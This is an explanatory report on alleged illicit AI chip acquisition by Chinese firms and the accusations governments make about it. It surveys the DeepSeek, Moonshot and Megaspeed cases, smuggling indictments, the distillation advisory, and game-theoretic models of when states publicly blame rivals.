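# Illicit AI compute between states: why governments allege, withhold or fabricate evidence

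## Rules on AI compute and accusations of breaking them

In February 2026 a US official claimed that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had trained its newest model on advanced Nvidia chips that US law bars from China. More such claims are likely, because governments now consider AI computing power worth counting and restricting, and some may eventually want to limit it by treaty. A government that suspects a rival of breaking a rule on computing power can accuse it publicly, raise the matter privately or say nothing. A government can also make an accusation it does not believe.

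### What AI compute is and why states count it

AI compute means the specialised chips, and the data centers that house them, that companies and governments use to train and run AI models. Training repeatedly adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model to improve its outputs, and the largest training runs occupy tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months. Running a finished model also takes chips, so the number of chips available limits how many copies can work at once. A country with more compute can train bigger models, run more experiments and use more AI labour to write code or design weapons.

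Compute is the ingredient of AI that a government has the best chance of counting or withholding from a rival. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to track, whereas chips are physical and very few firms can make the best ones. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML.

AI compute is usually counted in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip released in 2022. If a newer chip does arithmetic three times as fast, a cluster of 10,000 of them counts as 30,000 H100-equivalents. The conversion depends on what is measured. Nvidia's H200 does arithmetic no faster than the H100 but exchanges data with its memory about 1.4 times as fast, so 10,000 H200s count as either 10,000 or about 14,000 H100-equivalents. Two governments with identical intelligence could therefore honestly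 publish figures about 40% apart.

Military and economic planners want to estimate a rival's total AI compute because it helps them guess what models the rival will have in a year or two. An overestimate can push a government into racing an opponent who is far behind, and an underestimate leaves it unprepared. Officials who run export controls want to know whether the controls work. Negotiators could hardly agree on a cap without some idea of how much compute each side already has.

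### Export law and international agreements

Illicit compute is AI compute that someone acquired, hid or used in breach of a rule, and it matters a great deal who made the rule.

An export control is one state's domestic law. The US Commerce Department requires Nvidia and every other American exporter to get a licence before sending certain chips to certain countries. The rules still apply once the chips are abroad, so a reseller in Southeast Asia who passes controlled chips on to a Chinese buyer breaks US law, even if the reseller has never been to the United States. The US also applies its rules to some chips that foreign factories make with American software or equipment. Washington can prosecute people who break these rules if it can get hold of them. Otherwise it mostly relies on blacklisting, which bars American firms from supplying the offender without a licence.

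Because a single government writes these rules, it can change them alone. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip, was still the most advanced one that China could buy under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story. In the same week, the Commerce Department moved to tighten access further, including to chips in overseas data centers where Chinese entities rent computing power. An H200 in a Chinese data center may therefore be lawful or illicit depending on whether it was licensed, and a lawful rental contract in a third country could become illicit without China's agreement.

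An international agreement binds only the states that join it. Each party gives something up, such as some of its missiles, on the understanding that the others will do the same. Under Article 60 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, if one side of a two-party treaty breaches it seriously enough, the other may suspend or end it.

A Chinese company that buys smuggled chips may well break US law, but it doesn't break any commitment by its government, because China has never promised the United States that it would keep American chips out of Chinese data centers. China objects to the controls, and Stanciuc (2026) noted in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Beijing's most consistent request has been to reopen them.

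An accusation of breaking export law is made against a smuggler, a reseller or a company. It implicates the Chinese state only if the accuser also claims that officials arranged the purchase or knowingly allowed it. A government accused under another country's export law can dispute the facts or the meaning of the text, as a treaty party can, but it can also reply that the law does not bind it, which is harder to argue about a treaty it signed.

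An accusation about export law is also awkward for the accuser, which a treaty accusation need not be. The chips got through the accuser's own licensing system, often by way of firms in its own jurisdiction or those of its allies, so an official who announces a large smuggled cluster is admitting that the system failed on a large scale. Officials who want tougher rules may welcome that admission, but those who were running the old rules probably will not.

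Cheating on a treaty is direct evidence that a state may cheat on the next one, while evading another country's export law is weak evidence about how a state would treat a rule it had accepted. Evasion does show that companies can hide chips, which matters a lot for designing inspections. US commentary often fails to distinguish the two kinds of breach.

### What the United States and China have agreed

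As of 5 December 2026, the two governments have announced no limit on AI compute and no means of verifying one, though researchers have proposed agreements that would include both. The governments have only a dialogue, a channel for incidents and some very general statements by their presidents.

The US and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, which predates the talks of autumn 2026, counted the Lima statement as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The Geneva talks did not continue after the US administration changed.

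Talks restarted after President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May the Chinese Foreign Ministry said that the two leaders had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI (gov.cn). *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) described the September round as the first official talks of Trump's second term devoted only to AI. At a meeting in Manhattan on 20 September, Bessent proposed that each side notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. He presented this as a communication channel and nothing like a treaty, Stanciuc reported. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, the subject closest to illicit compute, were not up for discussion.

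Xi came to Washington that week. On the morning of 24 September, Trump said he wanted to leave super intelligence, his administration's preferred name for AI, "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). The White House nonetheless announced two results of the summit, a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with its next exchange due by November, and a bilateral channel for incidents (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). China's Foreign Ministry confirmed both in a one-page statement and also mentioned a planned memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries (Associated Press story in ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

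Nobody has said publicly what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. The channel seems unlikely to carry complaints about hidden chips, because a smuggling complaint concerns an offence by one country, while a warning about a runaway AI system concerns a danger to both. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a commentator's proposal and not a description of the agreed channel, would limit the channel to voluntary notifications about shared risks such as malfunctions, theft by third parties and misuse by non-state groups. Hostile acts attributed to a state would go through other channels.

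Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in a post that Stan quoted that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". That position would presumably rule out a compute limit with inspectors.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Trump told NBC that they had agreed it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but conceded that "we didn't get into the definition" of minimum, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day he said he opposed strong regulations to control AI. Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi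 called for more coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control, but does not mention an agreement on military decisions, guardrails or chips. Nine days after the meeting, neither government had explained how the military understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open, and Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that the presidents expected to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

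For now, then, any US accusation over Chinese compute is an accusation under US export law.

### What a government can know and what it can show

Attribution is a judgment about who carried out a hidden act, and public attribution is the announcement of that judgment. With compute, analysts may make separate judgments about whether a data center holds a certain chip, how the chips got there, which company runs them, and whether government officials knew. They can be nearly certain about the chips but only guessing about the officials, and a short public statement can easily hide the difference.

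A compliance finding is a narrower kind of statement, in which a government formally says whether another state is keeping an agreement. The US State Department publishes a yearly report of such findings on arms control. Washington can attribute a smuggled cluster to a Chinese company today, but it cannot find China in breach because there is no compute agreement for China to break.

National technical means are a state's own monitoring tools, such as satellites, for checking whether others keep an agreement. The phrase comes from the US-Soviet arms treaties of the 1970s, in which each side promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring. Satellite images can reveal a large data center by its buildings, cooling equipment and power supply, but they cannot show which chips are inside or whether a licence covers them. Much of the evidence of illicit compute therefore has to come from shipping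 records, intercepted messages or someone inside the company.

Intelligence services closely guard their sources and methods, which are the people, devices and techniques they use to learn things. If a government publishes an invoice for smuggled chips, the company on the invoice can work out who had access to it, and the government gets no more invoices. The person who passed it on may go to prison. The disclosure cost is what a state loses by showing its evidence, chiefly future intelligence. It also gives honest and bluffing accusers the same excuse for withholding evidence, that they cannot reveal how they know.

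### The choices and their audiences

A government can respond to a suspicion, or to the lack of one, in five ways.

| Choice | What the government believes | What it communicates |
|---|---|---|
| Accuse in public | A violation happened | The violation, with as much evidence as it cares to show |
| Raise in private | A violation happened | The violation, to the accused or to a few allies |
| Stay silent | A violation happened | Nothing |
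| Exaggerate | A smaller violation happened, or one may have happened | A larger violation, or a certain one |
| Fabricate | It has no real evidence of a violation | A violation, sometimes with forged proof |

These categories overlap in practice. A government can exaggerate in private to an ally as easily as in public, and an anonymous briefing to a reporter is a public accusation that officials can later disown. The table omits honest mistakes because nobody chooses them, but outsiders cannot easily tell a mistaken accusation from an exaggerated or invented one. Silence is just as hard to interpret. It may mean that there was no violation, that nobody noticed one, or that somebody noticed and decided to keep watching.

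Each choice also has a different audience. The accused state hears every public accusation and learns from it what the accuser can see. It usually knows whether the claim is true, though perhaps less often with compute than with missiles, since a company that smuggles chips may not tell its government. A private complaint lets the accused state stop without losing face, but also gives it time to hide what it is doing better.

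Allies control much of the chip supply chain and can tighten their own rules, and they may receive evidence that the public never does. Neutral states host data centers and resellers, and must decide whether to cooperate with an investigation that could lose them business. They often have little means of checking a claim, which makes them a natural target for a false one. The domestic public and legislature can reward a government for toughness or punish it for letting the chips escape its controls.

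A government can address these audiences differently in the same week. The Commerce Department publicly announced its new chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting, but Bessent said the spying allegations involving Nvidia's former chief executive did not come up at the meeting.

An agreement can also give governments an inspecting body to take their evidence to, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks nuclear sites, but no such body exists for AI compute. A government could give such a body a confidential tip and let inspectors look for themselves. Any dispute would then be about the inspectors' own evidence, and the informant would stay hidden.

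## Accusations made so far over AI chips and models

No body inspects AI compute, so governments have taken their complaints to reporters, the courts and their own websites. Most of the accusations come from the US government and concern Chinese companies. The chips involved are usually Nvidia's Blackwells, the generation after the H100. Shipping a Blackwell to China has always required a US licence, and nobody has reported the US granting one.

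### DeepSeek's Blackwells

On 10 December 2025 The Information, a technology news site, cited unnamed sources in reporting that DeepSeek was building its next model with thousands of smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips. According to Bloomberg Law's summary, *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), the sources said that the chips first went into data centers in countries where Nvidia may sell them, that companies that develop server equipment inspected the sites, and that the smugglers then took the machines apart and shipped them to China.

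Nvidia replied that it had seen no substantiated evidence of "phantom data centers" built to deceive it and had received no tips about them. "While smuggling seems far-fetched, we pursue any tip we receive," a spokesperson added, according to ICT Business' *China Rejects Claims It Was Spying on Nvidia*. China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) reported that DeepSeek did not respond to a request for comment.

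On 8 December, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to China. The same day, the Justice Department announced a smuggling case over more than $160 million of H100s and H200s. TechRepublic's *Nvidia Calls DeepSeek Smuggling Claims ‘Far-Fetched’* reported Nvidia's denial but cited the case as a reason to take the claims seriously.

In late January, Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House China committee, wrote to the Commerce Secretary that Nvidia had given DeepSeek technical support for its R1 model, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026). He cited company records. The chips involved were H800s, which Nvidia had made for the Chinese market and US rules at first allowed, so the letter accused Nvidia of helping DeepSeek too much and did not accuse DeepSeek of smuggling.

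On 23 February 2026, a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips (*China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026). The official said the chips were likely in a DeepSeek data center in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China, and thought the model had probably also learned from the outputs of American models. The official would not say how the US government knew, presumably to protect a source, or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips.

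The official added that DeepSeek would probably remove the technical indicators that might reveal its use of American chips. This prediction would also explain any failure to find them.

DeepSeek and the Commerce Department did not respond to Reuters, and Nvidia declined to comment. The Chinese embassy objected to the "expansive use of export controls" but did not say whether there were Blackwell chips in Inner Mongolia.

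At the time, H200 shipments under Trump's December decision were still waiting on conditions the government had attached to its approvals. Two former Biden administration national security officials immediately used the news to argue against the sales. Chris McGuire said it showed the danger of exporting any AI chips to China, and Saif Khan said H200s would be a lifeline for Chinese companies short of domestic chips. The official declined to say how the claim would affect the decision on whether DeepSeek could buy H200s.

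The accusation did not quickly lead to a penalty. By June, a panel of several US agencies had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Commerce Department's blacklist, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

### What DeepSeek's released model showed

DeepSeek released its V4 model on 23 April 2026 in two sizes, Pro and Flash. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* noted that the company also published a technical report and that the design showed progress towards all-Chinese hardware and software. Some press reports said DeepSeek was training on Huawei's Ascend chips, but according to Hugging Face's *ai hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed*, the company has not disclosed this in its model cards or technical reports.

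DeepSeek published V4's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and they provide the best public evidence about its hardware. On 12 November, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, published Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, a forensic analysis of V4 and other Chinese models.

A model's weights start out as random numbers, which the chips generate from a starting value called a seed. The arrangement of those numbers depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has. Training changes the weights but leaves faint traces of the original values. DePue recovered the traces and searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and chip layout for ones that would reproduce them. The traces in V4-Flash matched a chip with 148 cores, as in Nvidia's Blackwell B200 and B300, and those in V4-Pro matched one with 152,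 as in the Blackwell GB200 and GB300.

Trying trillions of combinations will produce some good-looking matches by luck. DePue calculated that the best lucky match should reach about 8 sigma, where sigma measures how far a result stands above random variation. For the six Chinese models he linked to Blackwells, the strongest evidence ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and DePue reproduced the V4-Flash match on physical Blackwell chips.

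That is much better evidence than anything the US government has released, but it covers only part of what the official claimed. The match identifies the chips that generated the starting weights. It doesn't directly show that the same kind of chip did the training, though that is a natural inference. Unemployment Labs put the most likely numbers at 1,000 to 1,500 Blackwells for V4-Flash and 2,000 to 2,500 for V4-Pro, with wide ranges around both. These estimates fit The Information's "thousands".

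The official now looks right about the chip, but the weights contain no information about where the chips were, and the official's word is still the only evidence of their location. Location matters most for the legal question, because a Blackwell in Inner Mongolia almost certainly got there illegally, while a Blackwell in Malaysia may have been sold and rented out within the rules. At least one of the indicators that DeepSeek was supposed to remove survived.

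### Moonshot and chips outside China

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, faced a similar accusation in July 2026 after it released its Kimi K3 model. The US government alleged that Moonshot had bought Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds, according to *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026). White House adviser Michael Kratsios said that the company had gained access to high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand. DePue later analyzed K3, also matched it to Blackwells, and estimated that training took 2,000 to 3,000 of them.

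The US statements did not distinguish between buying chips and renting them, though the law at the time treated the two very differently. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by China Money Network, explained that the controls restricted where a chip went but not who used it, so a customer in Shenzhen could legally log in to chips in Malaysia. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in early August a US agency was still mapping how Chinese firms legally rented Nvidia chips overseas. Washington had therefore publicly criticised Moonshot for conduct that was probably legal in part. The Commerce Department moved to restrict such rentals only in November.

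In June, US officials worried that a gap in the rules had let Chinese firms acquire Nvidia Blackwell chips through overseas subsidiaries, and they issued guidance to close it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*).

The offshore clusters can be far larger than anything in the DeepSeek or Moonshot accusations. Unemployment Labs cites a Wall Street Journal report of about 36,000 Blackwells going into Malaysian data centers for use by ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. That is more than ten times the estimate for K3.

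### Megaspeed and the Shanghai loan papers

US authorities suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips, of smuggling chips to China. In early November 2026 The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials believed Megaspeed executive Alice Huang had been working for China's Ministry of State Security to gather information from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Nobody has publicly proven the allegation, and Nvidia said it had no reason to believe that its secrets or US national security were compromised, according to ChinaTechNews' *What Is Megaspeed?* (2026). Beijing rejected the claim. The Times published the story less than two weeks before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

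The officials showed no documents, but Bloomberg News reviewed filings by a Shanghai lender that list a GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan (about $14 million). The filings include a serial number and place the rack in a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang. The Business Times carried the story on 27 November in *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). A second company had described a GB200 server at the same site when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025.

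Jensen Huang once claimed that such machines were too big to smuggle. A GB300 rack is about two metres tall and can weigh more than 1,500 kg. The filings make his claim hard to defend, but they do not show how the rack reached Shanghai, and they are not evidence for or against the spying allegation.

The second lender was a leasing firm wholly owned by a local government agency in Shanghai, so someone at a state-owned lender accepted paperwork describing a server that no American firm could lawfully have sent there. This does not show that anyone in Beijing knew of the deal, and the leasing firm may not have cared about US export law at all.

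Private analysts have also tried to measure the total flow of restricted chips into China. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) argued in *No Red Flags*, a 4 December article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts had ended up there. Part of their public evidence is that China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan records server exports to China.

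They explain that China counts goods by where they were made and Taiwan by where it first ships them, so servers that pass through Malaysia create a gap between the two countries' figures even if no one broke a rule. The customs category also includes ordinary servers. Their stronger evidence is that servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary machines. The firm sells more detailed versions of these data to subscribers, so it has some commercial interest in the subject, but anyone can check the trade statistics.

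### Indictments

The US government has to show much more when it accuses somebody of smuggling in court than outside it. A grand jury, which hears only the prosecution, first decides whether there is probable cause to believe a crime took place. To convict, prosecutors must then prove guilt to a trial jury beyond reasonable doubt, and the defence can inspect the evidence and question the witnesses. If some of the evidence is secret, a judge can sometimes allow an unclassified summary under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980. Prosecutors who are unwilling to disclose what the judge requires may have to drop the charge, so they tend to build cases on emails, invoices and shipping papers.

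In March 2026, with Trump due to visit Beijing that spring, federal prosecutors in Manhattan brought the largest case so far. They charged three people connected with Super Micro, a Californian server maker, including one of its co-founders, over a scheme involving at least $2.5 billion in servers. According to the prosecutors, a company in Southeast Asia bought the servers and passed machines on to China, and the conspirators set out dummy servers to satisfy inspectors. This looks a lot like the deception that Nvidia had called far-fetched three months earlier. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro itself, which put two of the accused, both employees, on leave and cut ties with the third, a contractor.

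An FBI investigation of a smaller scheme led to an arrest on 1 October, a week after Xi's visit to Washington. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026) announced a three-count indictment against the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles, accused of smuggling more than $300 million in servers to China. Prosecutors alleged that he used false paperwork and shipped the servers through third countries.

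In the same announcement, the head of the FBI's counterintelligence division said that the defendant had allegedly sold the servers to "the Chinese government", whereas the prosecutor's statement mentioned only shipments to China. The FBI's statement is a rare public claim that the Chinese state itself was the customer. But a quotation in a press release is not part of the charges, and prosecutors need not prove who the final buyer was to convict someone of exporting without a licence.

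The main limitation of indictments as evidence about a rival's compute is that prosecutors seldom have to establish which company ended up with the chips or what it did with them. They charge the people they can reach, mostly middlemen, and prove that a shipment broke the law. Often a jury never hears the evidence because the defendant pleads guilty, as the Texas businessman at the centre of the $160 million case did in October 2025. DePue's analysis links chips to named models but has no information on how the developers got them. Nobody has yet publicly traced a smuggled shipment to a particular AI model.

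### The distillation advisory

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer who can copy some of a rival's results this way needs fewer chips of its own. OpenAI and Anthropic complained first, saying early in 2026 that Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, were distilling their models on a large scale. On 23 April, the day DeepSeek released V4 and a few weeks before Trump's trip to Beijing, the White House accused China of running "industrial-scale" campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

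On 8 September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI followed with a formal advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) from American models since at least late 2024. The firms allegedly got around geographic restrictions through a grey market of resellers known as "transfer stations". The agencies described this as a breach of the American companies' terms of use, which is a weaker charge than breaking export law.

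They also wrote that all this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness". That is a much weaker claim than saying the government directed it, and the agencies did not explain in that passage how they judged awareness likely.

This is the most detailed public accusation Washington has made over AI. The DeepSeek entry alone lists twelve American models and nine skills that the company allegedly copied from them. But some of the dates conflict. The agencies say the copying took place between late 2024 and mid-2025 and was used to train DeepSeek's R1 and V3. Their list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. Both came out after the alleged copying period and months after R1, which was released in January. DeepSeek kept updating its models during 2025, so careless drafting could explain the mismatch, and American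 companies' logs may well support the main claim. But the agencies did not publish those logs, so readers can check only the dates, which are wrong.

China answered within two days. Its Foreign Ministry dismissed "unfounded accusations and smears" (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). The Commerce Ministry's longer reply, in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), called the claims groundless but mostly defended distillation as a normal technique that American firms also use. A spokesperson threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese companies, but also offered to discuss the matter in the AI dialogue that the two presidents had agreed to hold. Bessent's meeting in Manhattan was eleven days away, and Xi's visit to Washington followed that same week.

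### Chinese accusations

In its reply, the Commerce Ministry in turn accused American firms of distilling a large number of Chinese models. It named no firm.

China made its best-known accusation on 31 July 2025, when the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor" risks in the H20, a weaker chip designed for Chinese customers. A backdoor is a hidden feature that lets an outsider track, control or disable a device. The regulator published no test results. It cited American lawmakers who wanted exported chips to carry location tracking, and claimed that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia could already locate its chips and shut them down remotely.

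Nvidia denied the claim the same day. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that Nvidia's chips had no backdoors or kill switches and that building them in would be a gift to hackers.

The US government blocked H20 sales in April and said in mid-July that they could resume. US and Chinese trade negotiators met in Stockholm earlier in the week of the summons. In August, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chip. China was also trying to move its firms to domestic chips, which would explain that advice whether or not the regulator believed the H20 had a backdoor.

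The lack of published evidence weakens the accusation more here than in the DeepSeek case. American officials cannot walk into a data center in Inner Mongolia, but Chinese companies already owned many H20s, and government engineers could have taken one apart. The underlying worry still had some basis. Two weeks after the summons, news outlets citing unnamed sources reported that US officials had hidden tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. However, the regulator's claim was about the chip itself, not devices added to shipments.

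In September 2025, while trade negotiators were meeting in Madrid, China's market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken Chinese antitrust law after buying the networking company Mellanox in 2020.

### The cases compared

| Case | Form | Evidence shown | Reply | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 backdoor, July 2025 | Public summons by a Chinese regulator | Remarks of US lawmakers and unnamed experts; no test results | Nvidia denied it | Chinese officials discouraged purchases |
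| DeepSeek's Blackwells, December 2025 and February 2026 | Press report, then an unnamed US official | None | Nvidia called smuggling "far-fetched"; DeepSeek was silent | Model weights point to Blackwells; location and route remain unproven |
| Super Micro, March 2026 | Indictment of three people | Allegations that prosecutors must prove in court | The company suspended two employees and cut ties with a contractor | Left to the courts |
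| Distillation, September 2026 | Advisory by three US agencies | Lists of firms, models and skills, with some dates that do not fit | China called it groundless and defended the practice | Both governments went ahead with AI talks |
| $300 million in servers, October 2026 | Indictment of one person | Allegations of false paperwork and third-country shipments | No plea yet when prosecutors announced the case | Left to the courts |
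| Megaspeed, November 2026 | Unnamed US intelligence officials, through the press | None from the officials | Nvidia saw no sign of compromised secrets; China denied spying | Loan papers place Blackwells at a linked Shanghai site; the spying claim remains unproven |

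## When a state gains by accusing a rival in public

In February 2026 a US official accused DeepSeek of training on banned chips. DeepSeek did not respond, and four months later the administration was still holding off on blacklisting it. An accusation may be worth making even if it brings no confession or penalty. Researchers have mostly studied the decision to accuse through cyberattacks, because governments have been accusing each other of those for much longer. Two formal models from this research help with compute, one about a victim facing a single culprit and one about a victim with several suspects.

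### The blame game

*Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) describes a game between an attacker and a victim. The attacker moves first. If it attacks, it gains G and the victim loses L. The victim then chooses whether to blame the attacker publicly.

The effect of public blame depends on whether the attacker is vulnerable to it. If it is, the attacker loses l and the victim gains g, which could come from a counterattack or a stronger reputation. The vulnerability may be technical, because the victim can hit back, or political, because exposure would hurt a government already in a weak position. If the attacker is not vulnerable, it loses nothing and the victim is worse off. The victim may look powerless, fail to follow through on a threat or suffer retaliation.

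In the model, a victim that knows which kind of attacker it faces loses c by blaming an invulnerable one and N by staying silent. A victim that has to guess loses C and n instead. Edwards and colleagues assume that C is at least as large as c, because blaming on little evidence does more damage to the victim's reputation. They also assume that N is at least as large as n, because the public is angrier with a government that clearly knows the culprit and does nothing.

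| After an attack | Victim blames | Victim stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker is vulnerable | Attacker gets G − l; victim gets g − L | Attacker gets G; victim gets −L − n (or −L − N if it knows) |
| Attacker is not vulnerable | Attacker gets G; victim gets −L − C (or −L − c if it knows) | Attacker gets G; victim gets −L − n (or −L − N if it knows) |

A victim that has to guess puts some probability, v, on the attacker being vulnerable. Blaming then brings g with probability v and costs C with probability 1 − v, while silence costs n for certain. The loss L makes no difference, because the victim has already suffered it. Blaming is the better choice when vg − (1 − v)C is greater than −n, which means that v must exceed a threshold:

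v* = (C − n) / (g + C)

(The paper's conclusion prints this formula with different signs, but that version does not follow from the payoffs.)

Suppose that C is 10, g is 6 and n is 2. The threshold is 8/16, or 0.5, so the victim should accuse only if it thinks the accusation is more likely than not to hurt. Now suppose that newspapers and legislators start demanding a response, and n rises to 6. The threshold falls to 4/16, or 0.25. With the same evidence against the same attacker, a government that would have stayed silent at 40% confidence now accuses. If n reached 10, the threshold would be zero, and the government would accuse at any level of confidence above that.

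The variable v is the probability that blame will hurt the accused, not the probability that the accused did it. A real government may doubt both. For example, it may be 80% sure it has the right culprit and think there is a 50% chance that a guilty culprit would suffer from exposure. If accusing an innocent state harms the government as much as accusing a guilty one that exposure can't hurt, v is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The government should then stay silent when n is 2 and accuse when n is 6.

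Victims that know whether their attacker is vulnerable always blame a vulnerable one, and blame an invulnerable one only if silence would hurt them more than a futile complaint (N greater than c). Edwards and colleagues use this to explain why Syria did not immediately blame Israel for destroying a nuclear facility that Syria was building. Syria probably knew who had done it, but it had no good way to respond, and complaining without responding would have made it look weak.

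### Why better attribution seldom deters

In the blame game, attackers rarely hold back even when victims can reliably identify them. An invulnerable attacker always attacks, whatever the quality of the victim's evidence. A vulnerable attacker whose victim is already willing to accuse on a guess compares its gain from the attack, G, with its loss from being blamed, l. Better evidence makes blame more certain but doesn't increase l, so an attacker that gains 5 from the attack and loses 3 from the blame attacks even when it is certain of being identified.

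Better attribution helps in one case, when the attacker is vulnerable and the victim is unwilling to accuse on a guess. The attacker estimates k, the probability that the victim knows who attacked. It expects to gain G − kl, so it attacks only if k is below G/l. If G is 3 and l is 12, it won't attack if it thinks there is more than a 25% chance that the victim knows. The victim could therefore prevent the attack by visibly improving its intelligence enough to raise k from 0.1 to 0.4. In other cases, Edwards and colleagues recommend making attacks less rewarding or blame more painful.

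The game has a single round, so C and c include any future consequences. It assumes that an attack took place and doesn't cover a victim blaming a state it knows to be innocent. A bigger problem is that nobody can measure g, C or n in advance, as Edwards and colleagues more or less concede, so the formula is more useful for showing which way a decision will move than for predicting it.

### When there are several suspects

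Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, modelled a defender with several potential attackers, at most one of which has an opportunity to attack in each round. The defender sees an imperfect signal and decides whom to punish, if anyone. It gains y from punishing a guilty party and loses 1 − y from punishing an innocent one, so its best policy is to punish a suspect when the probability of guilt exceeds 1 − y. Punishment means any response that harms its target, so a public accusation counts only if it harms the accused.

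The suspects affect each other even if they never communicate. When one becomes more aggressive, the defender blames it for more of the ambiguous attacks. The others are then less likely to be punished, so they attack more too. In *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, an article for general readers, Baliga and colleagues warned Washington that concentrating on China and Russia tempts other adversaries to be more aggressive.

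Attribution can go wrong when the defender sees an attack that never happened (a false alarm), misses a real one, or identifies the wrong culprit. Reducing false alarms always improves deterrence because it makes the remaining alarms more convincing. Detecting more attacks helps if the defender can tell who carried out the additional ones, but can weaken deterrence if it cannot.

In their example of the harm, Iran defends itself against Israel and Saudi Arabia. In each round, Israel can attack, Saudi Arabia can attack, or neither can, with equal probability. Iran punishes a country only if it is more than 75% sure of that country's guilt. Iran misses a third of all attacks. Every Israeli attack it detects produces an "Israeli" signal, but so do half of the Saudi attacks it detects. The other half produce a signal that can only mean Saudi Arabia. Under the threat of punishment, Israel attacks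 in 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia in 50%. An "Israeli" signal therefore makes Iran 76% sure that Israel is guilty, which is just enough for Iran to punish it.

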